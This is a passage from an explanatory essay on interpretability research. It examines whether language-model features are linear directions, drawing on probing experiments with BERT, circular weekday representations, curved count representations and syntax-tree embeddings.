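The experiments on BERT's vectors showed that a network can ignore information that a probe finds. Even when the network does use a property, the probe's direction can be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a network stores tense as a number *s* in vectors of the form (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *n* is an unrelated property. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *s* perfectly because *n* cancels. But changing only the tense moves the vector along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead raises *s* by 2 and also lowers *n* by 1.

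*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularised probes, which are trained without a penalty for large weights, favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

Deleting a subspace and checking whether a probe can still find the property is no more reliable. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* gives an invented example in which a model uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One coordinate encodes number and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb's identity still determines its number. A test that required complete removal would reject the correct subspace or require deleting the verb's identity too. This may partly explain why Elazar and colleagues had to remove almost all of BERT's dimensions to delete dependency relations.

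Combining the number component of one text with the remaining components of others, as if the two varied independently, breaks the correlation. With this method, a one-dimensional subspace contained much of the information about verb number and could control the number of the verbs that two language models produced. The same method failed to control grammatical gender in French, so it does not find a usable direction for every grammatical category.

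### From some features to all

Even if one feature passes all these tests, others may not. Lee and colleagues found that much of the literature nevertheless assumes the hypothesis holds generally. Their survey lists 11 papers that report supporting examples, 6 that report counterexamples, and 38 that assume the hypothesis to justify a method, such as linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. Results from these methods are still valid observations, but methods that can only find directions are unlikely to reveal that a feature has some other form.

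Lee and colleagues support this warning with the kernel probe, which is a weak example because a linear map could have produced the same trees. The failure to find a linear map from companies to their chief executives is a better example. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that relations tend to become linear when the related words often occur together in the training data. If that is the cause, one can't infer that rare facts are represented linearly because common ones are.

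The mathematical arguments for linear concepts concern the last layer, but experiments on features such as sentiment and truthfulness usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. BERT's syntax trees are also clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider the reason for this mismatch an open problem.

### Circles and curves

The best-known challenge to the idea that every feature is a direction is the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with a similar circle of months. If the circle of weekdays has a radius of 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, which gives these positions:

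| Day | Position | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0.00, −0.87) |

The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, so no single direction represents "the next day" in the way that one leads from "king" to "queen". But rotating the plane by 51.4° takes each day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map. The relation is therefore linear in the sense of Hernandez and colleagues' equation, where the matrix *W* is this rotation instead of the identity.

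Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to the strong reading of the hypothesis, while Olah's version allows it because it requires only addition and scaling. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Olah's version would be trivial if any group of dimensions counted as one feature, since the entire space would then qualify. Engels and colleagues therefore exclude any multidimensional feature that can be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The circle passes this test because each of its two coordinates restricts the values the other can take.

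Other features lie on more complicated curves. According to Lee and colleagues, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers in two-digit additions as points on a spiral, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model does the same for the chemical elements. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to break lines of text at a fixed width, its vectors for the number of characters so far lay on a curve in a subspace of a few dimensions.

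If counts lie on a suitably bent curve, the next layer can detect a particular count in one step, an advantage that Elhage and colleagues also claim for directions. A weighted sum of the coordinates can then be larger at 40 than at both 30 and 50. Along a straight line it can't, because any weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant.

Such curves are hard to classify under Olah's version of the hypothesis because the result depends on how the count is interpreted. If a higher count means a stronger feature, the feature's vector changes direction as the feature gets stronger, which is evidence against linearity. If the counts are instead different values of one multidimensional feature, and the feature's strength is separate from its value, the curve is consistent with linearity.

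Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that would be non-linear on either reading. It packs two numbers *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, into one:

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a whole number and ⌊*Zx*⌋ means *Zx* rounded down. With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.52, the result is 0.352. The first decimal place of *t* records *x* roughly, and the remaining places record *y*. Raising *x* to 0.39 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.42 makes *t* jump to 0.452, so *x* does not add to the vector in proportion to its strength. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such schemes widely, because they would be hard to learn and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them.

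The closest real example in Lee and colleagues' survey comes from a recurrent network, an older design. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that it encodes token positions in concentric layers, like an onion's. A vector's length then helps to show which position it belongs to, whereas in a linear representation it would show how strong a feature is.

### Was the syntax tree an early case?

Like the circle of weekdays, BERT's syntax trees lie in a subspace that a linear map can isolate, and the information is in how the points are arranged within that subspace rather than along one line. In hindsight, one could call the 2019 syntax tree result an early example of a multidimensional feature.

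The circle and the tree embedding differ in what their points represent. Each day has a fixed place on the circle, which a single vector encodes. A word has no fixed place in a syntax tree, and its distance from another word depends on both words' vectors. An exact tree embedding can also be split into perpendicular edges, while the circle cannot be split into independent parts. The edges would be ordinary linear features only if each relation always had the same direction. This is impossible in an exact embedding when a relation occurs twice in a sentence, because the two edges must be perpendicular.

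The same difference separates the trees from a wider version of the hypothesis, which Park and three co-authors proposed in their follow-up on categories. They represent a category such as "animal" as a vector, and a set of alternatives, such as mammals, birds and fish, as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each alternative. They tested this on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models. The words of a sentence in an exact tree embedding also form the corners of a polytope, but each new sentence has its own polytope, while the corner for "bird" is part of the model's vocabulary and stays fixed.

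Tree distance therefore fits neither the original hypothesis nor its extension to multidimensional features. It relates to what neuroscientists call the binding problem, which Elhage and colleagues explicitly set aside. If a network represents a red triangle and a blue square by adding vectors for "red", "triangle", "blue" and "square", the sum is the same as for a blue triangle and a red square. Grammar poses the same problem, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words. BERT has a separate vector for each word, which helps, but it still has to record which verb a subject belongs to. It could do so by placing linked words close together in a subspace.

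Wattenberg and Viégas took up this problem in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of ways networks might combine features into relations. They cite Paul Smolensky's 1990 proposal to multiply vectors instead of only adding them. Multiplying every coordinate of "red" by every coordinate of "triangle" gives a grid of numbers for the pair. The grids for a red triangle and a blue square add up to a different total from the grids for a blue triangle and a red square, so the pairs stay distinct. But two vectors of 768 numbers produce a grid of 589,824, so a network with vectors of 768 numbers could store only a compressed version.
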